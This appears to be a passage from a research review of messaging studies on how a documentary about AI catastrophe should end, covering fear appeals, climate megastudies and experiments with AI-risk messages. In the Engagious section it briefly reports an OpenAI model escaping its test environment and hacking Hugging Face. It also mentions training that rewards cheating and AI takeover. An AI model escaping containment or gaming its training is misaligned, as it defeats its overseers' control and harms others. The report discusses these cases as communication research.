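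A message that doesn't mention efficacy also differs from one that denies it. Most smokers already know that quitting would help, so a campaign can frighten them without telling them that. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated the two cases in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, which covers 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Fear appeals that cast doubt on the recommended response still had a positive effect of 0.23, and those that called it difficult had an effect of 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

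None of this shows that a fatalistic ending is harmless. Researchers rarely try to lower people's sense of efficacy, because many consider it unethical, and the doubts they do raise are mild. One message, for example, warned that people could catch HIV even while using a condom. A film that tells viewers it is too late for anything to work goes much further.

### What else the fear studies suggest for a film

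Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people the recommended response works was the only kind of efficacy information that clearly helped. Fear appeals that included it had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Encouraging people about their own abilities made almost no difference, but this finding is weaker because only one of the articles they collected had varied such encouragement by itself. These results favour the director spending more of her last minute on why inspections would catch a cheating laboratory, and less on telling viewers that they have the power to change things.

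Making a message more frightening probably won't make it more effective. In 21 samples where researchers compared at least three levels of fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that moderately and highly frightening messages worked equally well. Fear appeals worked better when they asked people to do something once (effect size 0.43) than when they asked for repeated effort (0.21), so a viewer may be more willing to write one letter than to join a campaign. However, researchers tested the two kinds of request in different studies, which also differed in other ways.

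The evidence fits an AI documentary poorly. About 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín concerned health, and nearly half of their samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for fear appeals about the environment or society, with an uncertainty range from almost nothing to 0.45, and environmental appeals had an effect of just 0.06 in the later analysis. Most participants also had to sit through the message, whereas a frightened viewer at home can switch to something else.

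### How hope can raise efficacy or breed complacency

Hope can change either of the two judgements in Witte's model. A viewer who learns that inspectors could find a hidden data centre may start to think that a treaty would work, which raises perceived efficacy. Another viewer may learn that brilliant engineers are already working on the problem and decide that the danger is smaller than it seemed, which lowers perceived threat. Both viewers leave the cinema more hopeful, but the second has less reason to act than before.

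Suppose the urge to act is threat multiplied by efficacy, each scored from 0 to 10. A viewer who starts at 8 for threat and 2 for efficacy scores 16. If the film raises efficacy to 5 and leaves threat unchanged, the score rises to 40. If it raises efficacy to 5 but cuts threat to 3, the score falls to 15. These numbers are invented, and Witte and Allen didn't find in their data that threat and efficacy multiply. But adding the two scores ranks the three cases the same way: 10 at the start, 13 when only efficacy changes and 8 when both do.

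Researchers disagree about whether hope or pessimism does more to motivate climate action. *Can you picture it?* (Troy, Norman and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which more hopeful people were more willing to take climate action or support climate policy. Action could also cause hope, since people who join a campaign may become hopeful because of the company. The review also cites work in which pessimistic messages produced stronger intentions to act than optimistic ones, and a warning from some psychologists that good news can create a false sense of security.

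Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure hope. Troy and colleagues averaged people's ratings of how hopeful, optimistic and encouraged they felt. Someone who badly wants a treaty but thinks it unlikely might score lower on this scale than someone who assumes things will work out, although the first person may be more willing to campaign for the treaty.

They also mention the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen's theory that people act on a future they want when they compare it with the obstacles in the way and still think success is likely. This is a problem for the director, who gives a treaty at most a one-in-five chance. If she reports that accurately, her viewers may see how a treaty could happen but decide that it isn't worth working for. She could give them a nearer goal with better odds, such as getting one legislative committee to hold a hearing.

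### Dire warnings with and without a solution

The most famous climate study on this question, Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), starts from the idea that people want to believe the world is fair and orderly. A warning that children will suffer for something they didn't cause threatens this belief, and people can protect the belief by doubting the warning.

One of their two experiments compared dire messages that offered a solution with ones that didn't. Among people who believed strongly in a just world, messages with a solution reduced scepticism about climate change, while those without one increased it. People with a weak belief in a just world didn't show this pattern.

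All 45 participants in the other experiment watched the same bleak films, so it didn't test whether hopeful endings work better, although people often cite it as evidence against bleak ones. According to Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half the participants first unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", to strengthen their belief in a just world, and the other half unscrambled sentences that said the opposite. Everyone then watched two campaign videos, one of which showed a train speeding towards a little girl. Afterwards, the group with the strengthened belief was 29% more sceptical and 21% less willing to reduce its carbon footprint.

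That comparison can't show that a gentler film would have worked better, because nobody watched one. The groups also had only 22 or 23 people each, so a difference had to reach a *d* of about 0.6 to be statistically significant, which is roughly twice the average effect of a fear appeal. Small studies that find statistically significant effects tend to overstate them.

Both original authors later joined the team behind *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), which calls the first studies too small to give a reliable answer and proposes replications with 6,860 people in total. The proposal contains no results. Two members of that team, Abeles and Voelkel, have since helped run five replications of three highly cited climate messaging strategies, with 3,216 people. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of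 the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports only limited evidence of persuasion. Early results in this field have a poor enough record that the director shouldn't add a solution because of the 2011 study alone, but the meta-analyses of fear appeals give her a better reason to add one.

### A film with a different last six seconds

The closest test of the director's question is a set of three experiments in *Optimistic vs. Pessimistic Endings in Climate Change Appeals* (Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2020). The message was about a 26-year-old beekeeper in North Carolina who keeps hives on city rooftops and is losing bees as the seasons change. In the optimistic ending, she says younger beekeepers speak openly about climate change and will do something about it. The pessimistic ending is a warning that people could feed themselves for only about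 four years without honeybees, and that there will be very big trouble if nothing changes.

The first study used text and photographs. The second used a video, and a professional editor changed its last six seconds. Viewers also read the closing passages afterwards, so the ending they received was longer than six seconds. The third study used a nationally representative American sample and added a fatalistic ending, in which "it's just too late to turn things around".

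The researchers measured risk perception (how dangerous people thought global warming was) on a scale from 0 to 7, and emotional arousal (how intense people found the message) on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column gives the effect size calculated from their averages.

| Study and measure | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Fatalistic | *d*, pessimistic against optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people), risk | 5.20 | 5.66 | – | 0.24 |
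| Study 1, arousal | 3.75 | 4.44 | – | 0.45 |
| Study 2 (449 people), risk | 5.17 | 5.56 | – | 0.23 |
| Study 2, arousal | 4.02 | 4.49 | – | 0.29 |
| Study 3 (1,115 people), arousal | 3.22 | 3.69 | 3.74 | 0.25 |

The pessimistic ending raised perceived risk by about 0.4 points in each of the first two studies, a respectable effect for a change of a few sentences. The result just missed the usual significance threshold in the first study (*p* = 0.055) and met it in the second (*p* = 0.032).

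But people may have rated the risk higher because the pessimistic ending mentioned another danger, not because of its tone. Only that ending contains an alarming claim about the food supply, and the claim is exaggerated, since wheat and rice don't need bees. A cleaner test would give both groups the same facts and vary only the outlook.

The optimistic ending isn't a good conditional ending either. Viewers learn that young beekeepers are going to deal with the problem, but not what anyone else should do. In Witte's terms, it probably lowered the threat without raising efficacy much. Morris and colleagues have therefore shown that a warning worries people more than a reassurance does, but they haven't compared a warning with a film that names a remedy.

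### Why the third study doesn't show that gloom empowers people

In the third study, viewers rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that their own actions influence climate change. The three endings made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.761). If the endings had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about three times in four. With around 370 people per ending, the study would probably have detected a gap of 0.2 points, so any effect on this belief was small.

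Morris and colleagues nevertheless concluded that pessimistic endings increase people's belief that their own behaviour matters. They based this on finding that the pessimistic ending made viewers more emotional, and that more emotional viewers were more likely to say their actions counted. Multiplying the estimates for these two links gave an indirect effect of 0.09 points for the pessimistic ending and 0.10 for the fatalistic one.

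The researchers could randomly assign the endings but not the emotions. Someone who already cares about climate change is likely both to find the film intense and to believe in personal action, so the second link, between emotion and that belief, would appear even if the emotion changed nobody's mind.

Even if the link is real, emotion adds only about 0.09 points, and the total effect is close to zero, so the ending must have taken away about as much in some other way. A director who uses the ending gets both effects. The harmful one may have come from making the problem look too big for one person, which is what critics of gloomy films fear.

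The study is also weak evidence that fatalism does damage. Viewers of the fatalistic version, who were told that it was too late, were as emotional as those who saw the pessimistic ending and just as likely to think their actions mattered. But many of them may have missed the message. Viewers rated how positively the story ended, giving the fatalistic version 2.98 on average and the pessimistic version 3.36, a small difference for two such different claims. The optimistic version got 4.52. In the first study, the optimistic and pessimistic versions were much further apart, at 4.63 and 1.92.

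### Bright futures, dark futures and both together

Troy and colleagues compared descriptions of whole futures rather than last lines. They gave each of 382 American adults one of four short blog posts. One described a dark 2040 of floods and disease in which people had failed to act together. Another described a bright 2040 in which burning fossil fuels was illegal and farming had begun to restore the land. A third described the dark future and then the bright one, presented as humanity's two choices. The fourth was about washing hands. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for political views.

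| Blog post | Fear | Hope | Arguing against the post | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark future | 3.88 | 2.52 | 3.09 | 4.20 |
| Bright future | 2.07 | 3.99 | 3.57 | 3.78 |
| Dark, then bright | 3.21 | 3.09 | 3.54 | 3.68 |
| Handwashing | 1.63 | 3.55 | 2.86 | 3.65 |

The posts changed how people felt, but it is unclear whether they changed what people planned to do. Intentions were highest after the dark post, 0.55 points above the handwashing group, but the differences between the four groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). A study with more than about 95 people per group might have settled whether they were. As with Morris and colleagues, the claim that the dark post motivated people through fear rests on an indirect statistical path, from the post to fear and from fear to intentions, and frightened readers may already have cared more.

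The bright post left readers more hopeful than the dark one, but not significantly more hopeful than one about handwashing. It also didn't make a good future easier to imagine, which was one of its main purposes. Readers argued against it more than against the handwashing post, perhaps because they found it unrealistic or didn't want fossil fuels banned. Those who doubted that people can tackle climate change together argued the most, and only readers with above-average faith in collective action became more hopeful.

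The combined post most resembles a film with eighty-five minutes on the danger and five on the way out. Its readers were almost as frightened as those who read only the dark half, and no more hopeful than the handwashing group. Troy and colleagues suggest that what people read first may have overshadowed the rest, or that readers couldn't tell which future was more likely. They didn't test the reverse order, so the first explanation is a guess. If the second is right, stating the odds of each future could help, and the director already has reason to do that. A hopeful ending may comfort an audience much less than critics of such endings suppose.

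### The largest comparisons

Small experiments with different messages are hard to compare, so researchers have started running megastudies, which test many messages on one large sample. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) used a sample of 59,440 people in 63 countries to test 11 approaches proposed by other experts.

The most effective approach differed by outcome. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened belief in it most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support most, by 2.6%. Frightening and saddening people raised their willingness to share climate information most, by 12.1%. The effects were largely confined to people who weren't already sceptical of climate change.

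The researchers also gave participants an effortful task that earned contributions to a tree-planting organisation. None of the 11 approaches made people do more of it, and several made them do less. The gloomy message greatly increased sharing, but it didn't increase the one outcome that took some effort. Sharing takes a second, and people may feel they have done their part once they have passed a warning on, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

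The 2026 megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. It was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before anybody knew the results and the researchers couldn't drop disappointing ones. Six messages improved several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

According to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the megastudy, the most successful messages emphasised that scientists agree about human-caused climate change and prepared readers for false claims that they don't. A message about protecting the purity of American land also did well. Both rely more on their content and audience than on a hopeful tone. Voelkel and colleagues also found that the messages worked about equally well across party lines, which is a reason to doubt Morris and colleagues' suggestion that bleak endings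 are especially useful for reaching conservatives.

### Which tone serves which purpose

If the director mainly wants viewers to worry more, the climate evidence favours a bleak ending. Its advantage over a reassuring one is about a quarter of a standard deviation. But these experiments measured whether people saw more risk, and seeing more risk is an improvement only for viewers who had underestimated it.

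The case for bleakness is also strongest if she wants people to share the film. The evidence comes from tens of thousands of people, but it covers only what they said they were willing to share. The most widely shared clip may also be the grimmest thirty seconds, without the remedy.

Neither fear nor hope is clearly better at increasing policy support. The approach that worked best in the 63-country study was asking people to write a letter to the future, which is an activity more than an emotional tone. A director could use this by asking viewers to write to someone who will be their age in 2045.

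Nobody has found a tone that reliably gets people to give money or effort. Fear appeals change behaviour in health studies, but there the remedy is often a single visit to a clinic. Viewers of a film about AI need something similarly specific to do, and the director may achieve more by having volunteers at the cinema door with a petition than by rewriting the narrator's last line.

### Why AI may be different

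In the 63-country study, 86% of participants recognised the threat of climate change and 70% supported policies against it, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Messages had little room to raise those numbers. By contrast, many people have never heard a careful argument that AI could take control from humans, so a first film about it might change their minds more. It might also fail completely if they treat it as science fiction and never get past Witte's first judgement.

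A communicator about AI also has no equivalent to one of the strongest climate messages, that scientists agree people are warming the planet. AI researchers don't agree on the odds of a catastrophe, so the director can truthfully say only that many of them take the danger seriously.

Efficacy is also harder to offer for AI risk than for climate change. People can cut their own emissions, and physicists can calculate what a given cut would do. Nothing people do at home makes superintelligence safer, so viewers can influence it only through governments and companies. Nobody has yet shown that a treaty would hold or that alignment is solvable. Advice to tell people that a response works assumes that the communicator knows of one that does. The director could honestly say only that she expects a slowdown with inspections to reduce the risk.

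Finally, climate damage can be more or less severe. Two degrees of warming is better than three, so it is almost never too late to help, and a campaigner can tell a fatalist so. If humans permanently lost control to AI, there would be nothing left to limit. People can still lower the odds of that beforehand, but a lower probability is harder to see than a cooler summer. Viewers may therefore find it easier to believe that their efforts were wasted, and fatalism could do more harm in a film about AI than one would expect from any of the climate experiments.

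## What experiments with AI-risk messages have found

Only a few researchers have tested messages about AI catastrophe on the public. One of the first was Johanna Roniger, who compared a frightening article with a hopeful one for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Her study is also the closest to the director's question.

### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe because somebody misused them or nobody could control them. The fear article covered only the dangers. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce the dangers. The mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope.

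| What Roniger asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| How large the risk is | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant difference among the three |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the fear article |
| Plans to read or talk more about AI risk | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fear and hope articles |

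The fear article had its clearest effect on extreme ratings. Of those who read it, 9% gave the existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating. But they found the article less credible, which Roniger estimates reduced its effect.

In Roniger's study, readers of the hopeful article showed the highest average support for AI regulation, but the gap between them and readers of the other two articles was small enough to be due to chance. People often get this result wrong. For example, an automatic summary of Roniger's post on the Effective Altruism Forum stated that the hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". With about 300 people in each group, the study would usually have detected a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the effect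 that Morris and colleagues found when they changed the ending of a climate message. It could have missed a smaller advantage for either tone.

Hopeful feelings don't seem to explain why support for regulation was so high among the hope article's readers. Readers who felt more fear tended to support regulation more, whichever article they had read. The hope article's readers were more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. This fits the extended parallel process model, in which people act on a threat when they believe the response will work. However, Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not readers' beliefs about regulation, so people who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to say it would work.

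The result on the pause matters more to a director who wants AI development to slow down. The fear article raised support for a pause the most, and readers who felt hopeful supported one less. Someone who has just read that capable people are reducing the danger can still want an agency to supervise them, but has less reason to want all AI development to stop.

The mixed article is most like a frightening film with a hopeful ending. Its readers saw less risk than those who read only about the dangers, but their support for regulation was not detectably different. This suggests that a turn towards hope reduces worry somewhat without measurably increasing support for regulation. However, the mixed article also contained different information, so the hopeful turn may not have caused the difference.

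### How far to trust Roniger's results

Roniger used only one article for each tone. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, pointed out that some other property of the articles could explain the differences. If the fear article had a clearer example, for instance, that example rather than the tone might have caused them. Using several articles for each tone would have made such an explanation less likely.

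Roniger also measured many outcomes, and at the usual threshold about one comparison in twenty will look significant even when there is no real effect. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution. All her outcomes were answers to survey questions, so nobody knows how many readers later started the conversations they planned.

Roniger collected her data before 2025, and Americans have become more worried about AI since then. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's survey of American fears for the first time in spring 2026. AI's harm to the political process ranked third and its harm to the economy seventh. These aren't fears of extinction, but people who are already uneasy about AI may react differently to a frightening article than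 Roniger's readers did.

### Which AI dangers move people to act

Newer studies have mostly compared extinction with other harms from AI. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in 2026. The researchers measured how willing participants were to act after reading about harms from AI. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38.

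The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the scores relative to the most effective topic. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, or that extinction moved nobody.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure combines participants who read about different harms, so it doesn't show which harm led to the most signatures. Social Change Lab noted in its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects, that messages that work in an experiment might not mobilise people outside it.

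*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found a similar ranking in the United States. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety. The team wrote three messages on each of six themes and tested them on 1,063 people over two days in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

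Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. These detailed results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that extinction came last in every group.

Forcing people to choose shows which message they prefer, but not how strong each message is. If all four messages on the screen would make someone sign a petition, one still has to come last. The method also relies on people predicting what would move them, which they may do badly. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

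Three messages is also a small sample for judging a theme. One mental health message, in which a user says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the mental health messages would have scored about zero, meaning people chose them as best and worst almost equally often. A differently worded extinction message might also have done better.

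Still, researchers in two countries used different methods, and both groups found that messages about extinction moved people least. That is fairly good evidence that a short message about extinction moves the general public less than one about a nearer harm. It doesn't show whether a long film about extinction would move people more with a bleak or a hopeful ending.

### Why extinction scores badly

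Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on messages about AI. People avoid thinking about their own death. They underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so a sudden takeover sounds unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

The first explanation doesn't fit their results very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than those about extinction. The third explanation fits better, since people have seen photographs of destroyed cities but not of an AI takeover.

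Trippenbach and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain the success of *The Day After*, a bleak television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion in 1983. Many viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is why the film worked, a frightening film about AI may work only if a real event has made the danger imaginable.

Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Like Roniger's findings about feelings, this doesn't establish causation, because people who were ready to campaign may also have been quicker to get angry. But the argument over fear and hope leaves out anger. The director could end on executives who admit the danger and keep building, which might leave viewers furious rather than hopeful or resigned. Nobody has compared such an ending with the others.

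The danger that worries people most may also differ from the one that gets them to act. Transformer's report on a London protest, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, mentions a Social Change Lab trial in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, but environmental harm was the most likely to mobilise them.

It also matters what people mobilise for. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs or chatbots will lead to independent audits and safety tests, which would also help against an AI takeover, but they admit that it might lead only to age limits and parental controls. Signing a petition against a noisy data centre counts as mobilisation, but it does little to bring about a treaty on superintelligence.

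### Whether the public is losing interest in the risk

Campaigners have cited a Seismic survey as evidence that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If warnings had become more common over the same period, that fall might suggest that they had failed.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written by Seismic's own researchers and published in November 2025, instead describes concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60%, citing a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's 2025 report. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Any two-year fall must therefore be measured from an earlier poll, and a change of wording or countries could account for much of the gap. The director would have good reason to rely on the halving only if somebody could show that both polls asked the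 same question.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Seismic also found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. This is compatible with 60% being concerned, because people can worry about several things and still rank one last.

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), some participants saw headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

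The catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but people stayed just as alert to present harms and worried much more about those than about catastrophe. A film that ends with extinction therefore probably won't make viewers care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. But reading a headline takes seconds, unlike watching a film, and the experiments didn't test whether the added fear led people to act.

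### What changed after a talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions for about 50, first from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave to the same questions before and after the event.

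The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so it could rise by 20 points if a few people near the middle moved up one range.

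Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show a pattern, but it would make sense if experts learned less from a single talk.

The survey had no control group, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice, or from pressure to agree with a speaker in the room. The comparison leaves out forty people who answered the first survey, and people annoyed by the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second. The audience was also unusual in that its median estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question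 in 2023.

The wording also matters for the question of endings, because Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The answers therefore correspond to the director's 60% risk without a deal, not to her total risk. A person could leave the hall with a higher estimate of the danger from unregulated AI and more hope that governments would regulate it, but the survey would record only the first change.

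Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Almost everyone in the audience already agreed at the start, so the event provides little evidence on whether a blunt message persuades people who think the problem is unimportant.

### A message that moves from present harms to remedies

The research firm Engagious tested messages on people who were less obviously interested in AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026, with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

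The firm recommends starting with problems people already have, such as lost jobs and harm to children. The message then describes a recent incident in which an AI system misbehaved, moves on to possible catastrophes, and finishes with specific laws. In this report's terms, this is a conditional ending.

Describing an actual incident seems to have made a large difference. In the first round, the script supported its warnings by quoting Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the quotations with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings of catastrophe that had sounded like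 fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

The second script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it complained that AI was dehumanising instead of saying that it made people dumber. Its groups met at least two weeks after the first ones. Engagious also gives no scores or participant numbers, so its evidence that the incident caused the change is weaker than an experiment would provide. But the finding fits the idea that people must be able to imagine a danger before they take it seriously.

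Participants supported all six proposed laws whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, a way to switch AI off in a crisis, and tighter export controls on chips. As in Roniger's study, people didn't need the most frightening message to support regulation. But these laws are much less demanding than a pause, the proposal for which fear increased support most.

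Specific proposals did better than "more regulation", particularly among conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted the rules would work, because companies might ignore them or officials might enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. These doubts are another reason for the director to show how inspectors would catch violations.

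Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against safety rules. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about longer lives, abundant food and economic growth. They also didn't believe that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor. Viewers might also disbelieve similar scenes in a reassuring film. But participants may have distrusted the script because it opposed regulation, not because it was hopeful.

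### Why these studies cannot settle the choice of ending

Most of these researchers varied the subject of their messages. Social Change Lab and Trippenbach et al. compared extinction with other harms, and Hoes and Gilardi compared catastrophe with present problems and benefits. Kestin and Soares gave all participants the same event, and Engagious did not test its safety script with a different ending. Only Roniger kept the subject fixed and varied the tone, changing it throughout each article.

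The difference matters because the director has already chosen her subject. Learning that people care more about jobs won't help her make them care more about an AI takeover. She could open with jobs, as Engagious suggests, but she would still have to decide what to show in the last five minutes.

### The missing experiment

In a decisive experiment, everyone would watch the same first eighty-five minutes of a film, and researchers would then randomly assign viewers to a reassuring, conditional or pessimistic ending, or to no ending. Researchers might leave out a fatalistic ending on ethical grounds, or show it and explain afterwards that people can still reduce the risk.

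The conditional and pessimistic endings should contain the same facts, which the endings of Morris and colleagues' beekeeper film did not. Both could give the director's odds and show the same inspectors at work, with one closing on the odds and the other on the inspectors. Roniger used only one article per tone. To avoid that problem, two editors could each make their own version of every ending.

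Before any other analysis, the researchers should check what viewers understood. They could ask viewers what odds of catastrophe the director gives and whether she thinks people can change them. If viewers of the two endings give the same answers, the experiment hasn't really compared two different messages.

The researchers would then count the actions viewers took. They could give each viewer a personal link to a petition, an easy way to write to a representative, and a small payment to keep or donate. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured how well AI persuades people by actions such as signing petitions and donating. A second survey about four weeks later would show whether viewers still saw the risk the same way and whether they had done anything since.

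Experiments that measure rare actions need many viewers. The table shows how many viewers each ending would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two endings at the usual significance threshold. The rates are illustrative.

| Outcome | Difference between two endings | Viewers needed per ending |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.25 standard deviations | about 250 |
| Perceived risk | 0.1 standard deviations | about 1,570 |
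| Signing a petition | 25% against 30% | about 1,250 |
| Writing to a representative | 2% against 3% | about 3,800 |

Testing four versions of the film would take about 5,000 viewers for the petition and 15,000 for the letters. Social Change Lab budgeted about $13,000 to recruit people for its message tests, but paying thousands of people to watch a ninety-minute film would cost far more. A ten-minute version would be cheaper, but the ending would make up a larger share of it.

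People who watch at home may also leave before the end. The researchers should still count everyone they assigned to each version. If they counted only people who finished, they might be comparing unusually patient viewers, and they would overstate how much an ending matters to a film's whole audience.

Screenings would be more realistic, and climate campaigners have shown how to track their effects. *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026), by the climate research centre CAST, describes showings across Britain of a 50-minute film about climate and nature, usually followed by a discussion. It compares the number of screenings in each constituency with petition signatures and with whether the local MP backed the campaign. Each extra screening was associated with 17% higher odds that an MP who hadn't yet signed the campaign's call would sign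 it in a given week.

That doesn't show that the screenings persuaded anyone in parliament, because places with many screenings probably also have many active campaigners. Researchers could address this by randomly choosing which towns see which ending. They would need more viewers than in an online study, since people in the same room influence one another. If 80 people attend each screening, and differences between screenings account for 2% of the variation in responses, the petition comparison would need about 2.6 times as many viewers, or roughly 40 screenings per ending.

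The researchers should publish in advance what each result would mean. If the conditional ending produced more letters but left viewers believing that the director thinks disaster is unlikely, she would have to weigh the extra letters against misleading people. If the conditional and pessimistic endings produced about the same number of letters, she could use whichever expressed her view more accurately.

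## Telling people now or letting them find out later

A viewer who leaves the director's film reassured may later change his mind. A month later he might hear her tell an interviewer that she puts the risk at 60%, or he might reach a similar figure himself after thinking over something an engineer said in the film. Either way, he understands her warning later than if she had stated it plainly. Some communicators accept this delay because they think a softer message eventually convinces more people of the bleak view.

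Calling the viewer's later alarm a "realisation" assumes that the bleak view is right. The only thing he certainly learns late is the director's opinion. If the experts who put the risk at 1% are right, his move from calm to alarm is a mistake, and he benefited from the delay because it postponed that mistake.

### Two ways of finding out late

A soft ending can reassure people who later discover how worried its makers are. Something like this happened to a viewer of Hank Green's video about AI, who noticed that Green had left the word "extinction" out of a one-sentence statement on AI risk. On the blog fromjason.xyz, the viewer asked whether Green was "trying to spare us from anxiety" or wanted people just worried enough to visit ControlAI's website. Green leans towards thinking extinction is a silly idea, so he may have intended neither. But people who notice an omission like this start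 guessing at motives, and some feel betrayed.

In the other form, the maker leaves the argument unfinished. The director could show that developers can't read their models' aims, that training rewards cheating and that companies are racing, and then end the film there. Viewers would have to work out that people will probably lose control of AI. Nobody has reassured them, so they have less reason to feel betrayed, but they may never reach that conclusion.

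Both forms are gentler, because people can get used to one upsetting idea before they meet the next. Both might also reach people who avoid frightening films. In Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human*, the writer describes "blissfully burying my head in the sand" about AI until a picture on Netflix reading "What is AI?" caught her eye. She then watched the whole film. She might have scrolled past it if it had a blunter title, such as "We Will Probably Lose Control".

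People are also supposed to hold on to the conclusion of an unfinished argument because they reached it themselves. The evidence is mixed. In a 1952 experiment, Carl Hovland and Wallace Mandell gave students a talk on devaluing the currency. More than twice as many students moved towards the speaker's view when he stated his conclusion as when he left them to draw it. Daniel O'Keefe's 1997 meta-analysis also found that messages with explicit conclusions persuade more. Frank Kardes's 1988 study of advertisements found a partial exception. People with a strong reason to care about the product worked out the missing conclusion, and their opinions then came to mind faster. An unfinished argument may therefore suit the viewers who need the film least, because they already follow AI closely.

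Letting people find out later also leaves less time to act. A LatinaMedia.Co reviewer watched *The AI Doc* with her partner, who compared AI to industrial pollution. The United States created its Environmental Protection Agency only after rivers had burned and the air had turned toxic, and much of the damage was permanent. Her review, *"The AI Doc" Wants Hope in the Age of Machines*, warns that AI may already be embedded in hospitals, courts and armies by the time society agrees on guardrails.

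### How The AI Doc ends

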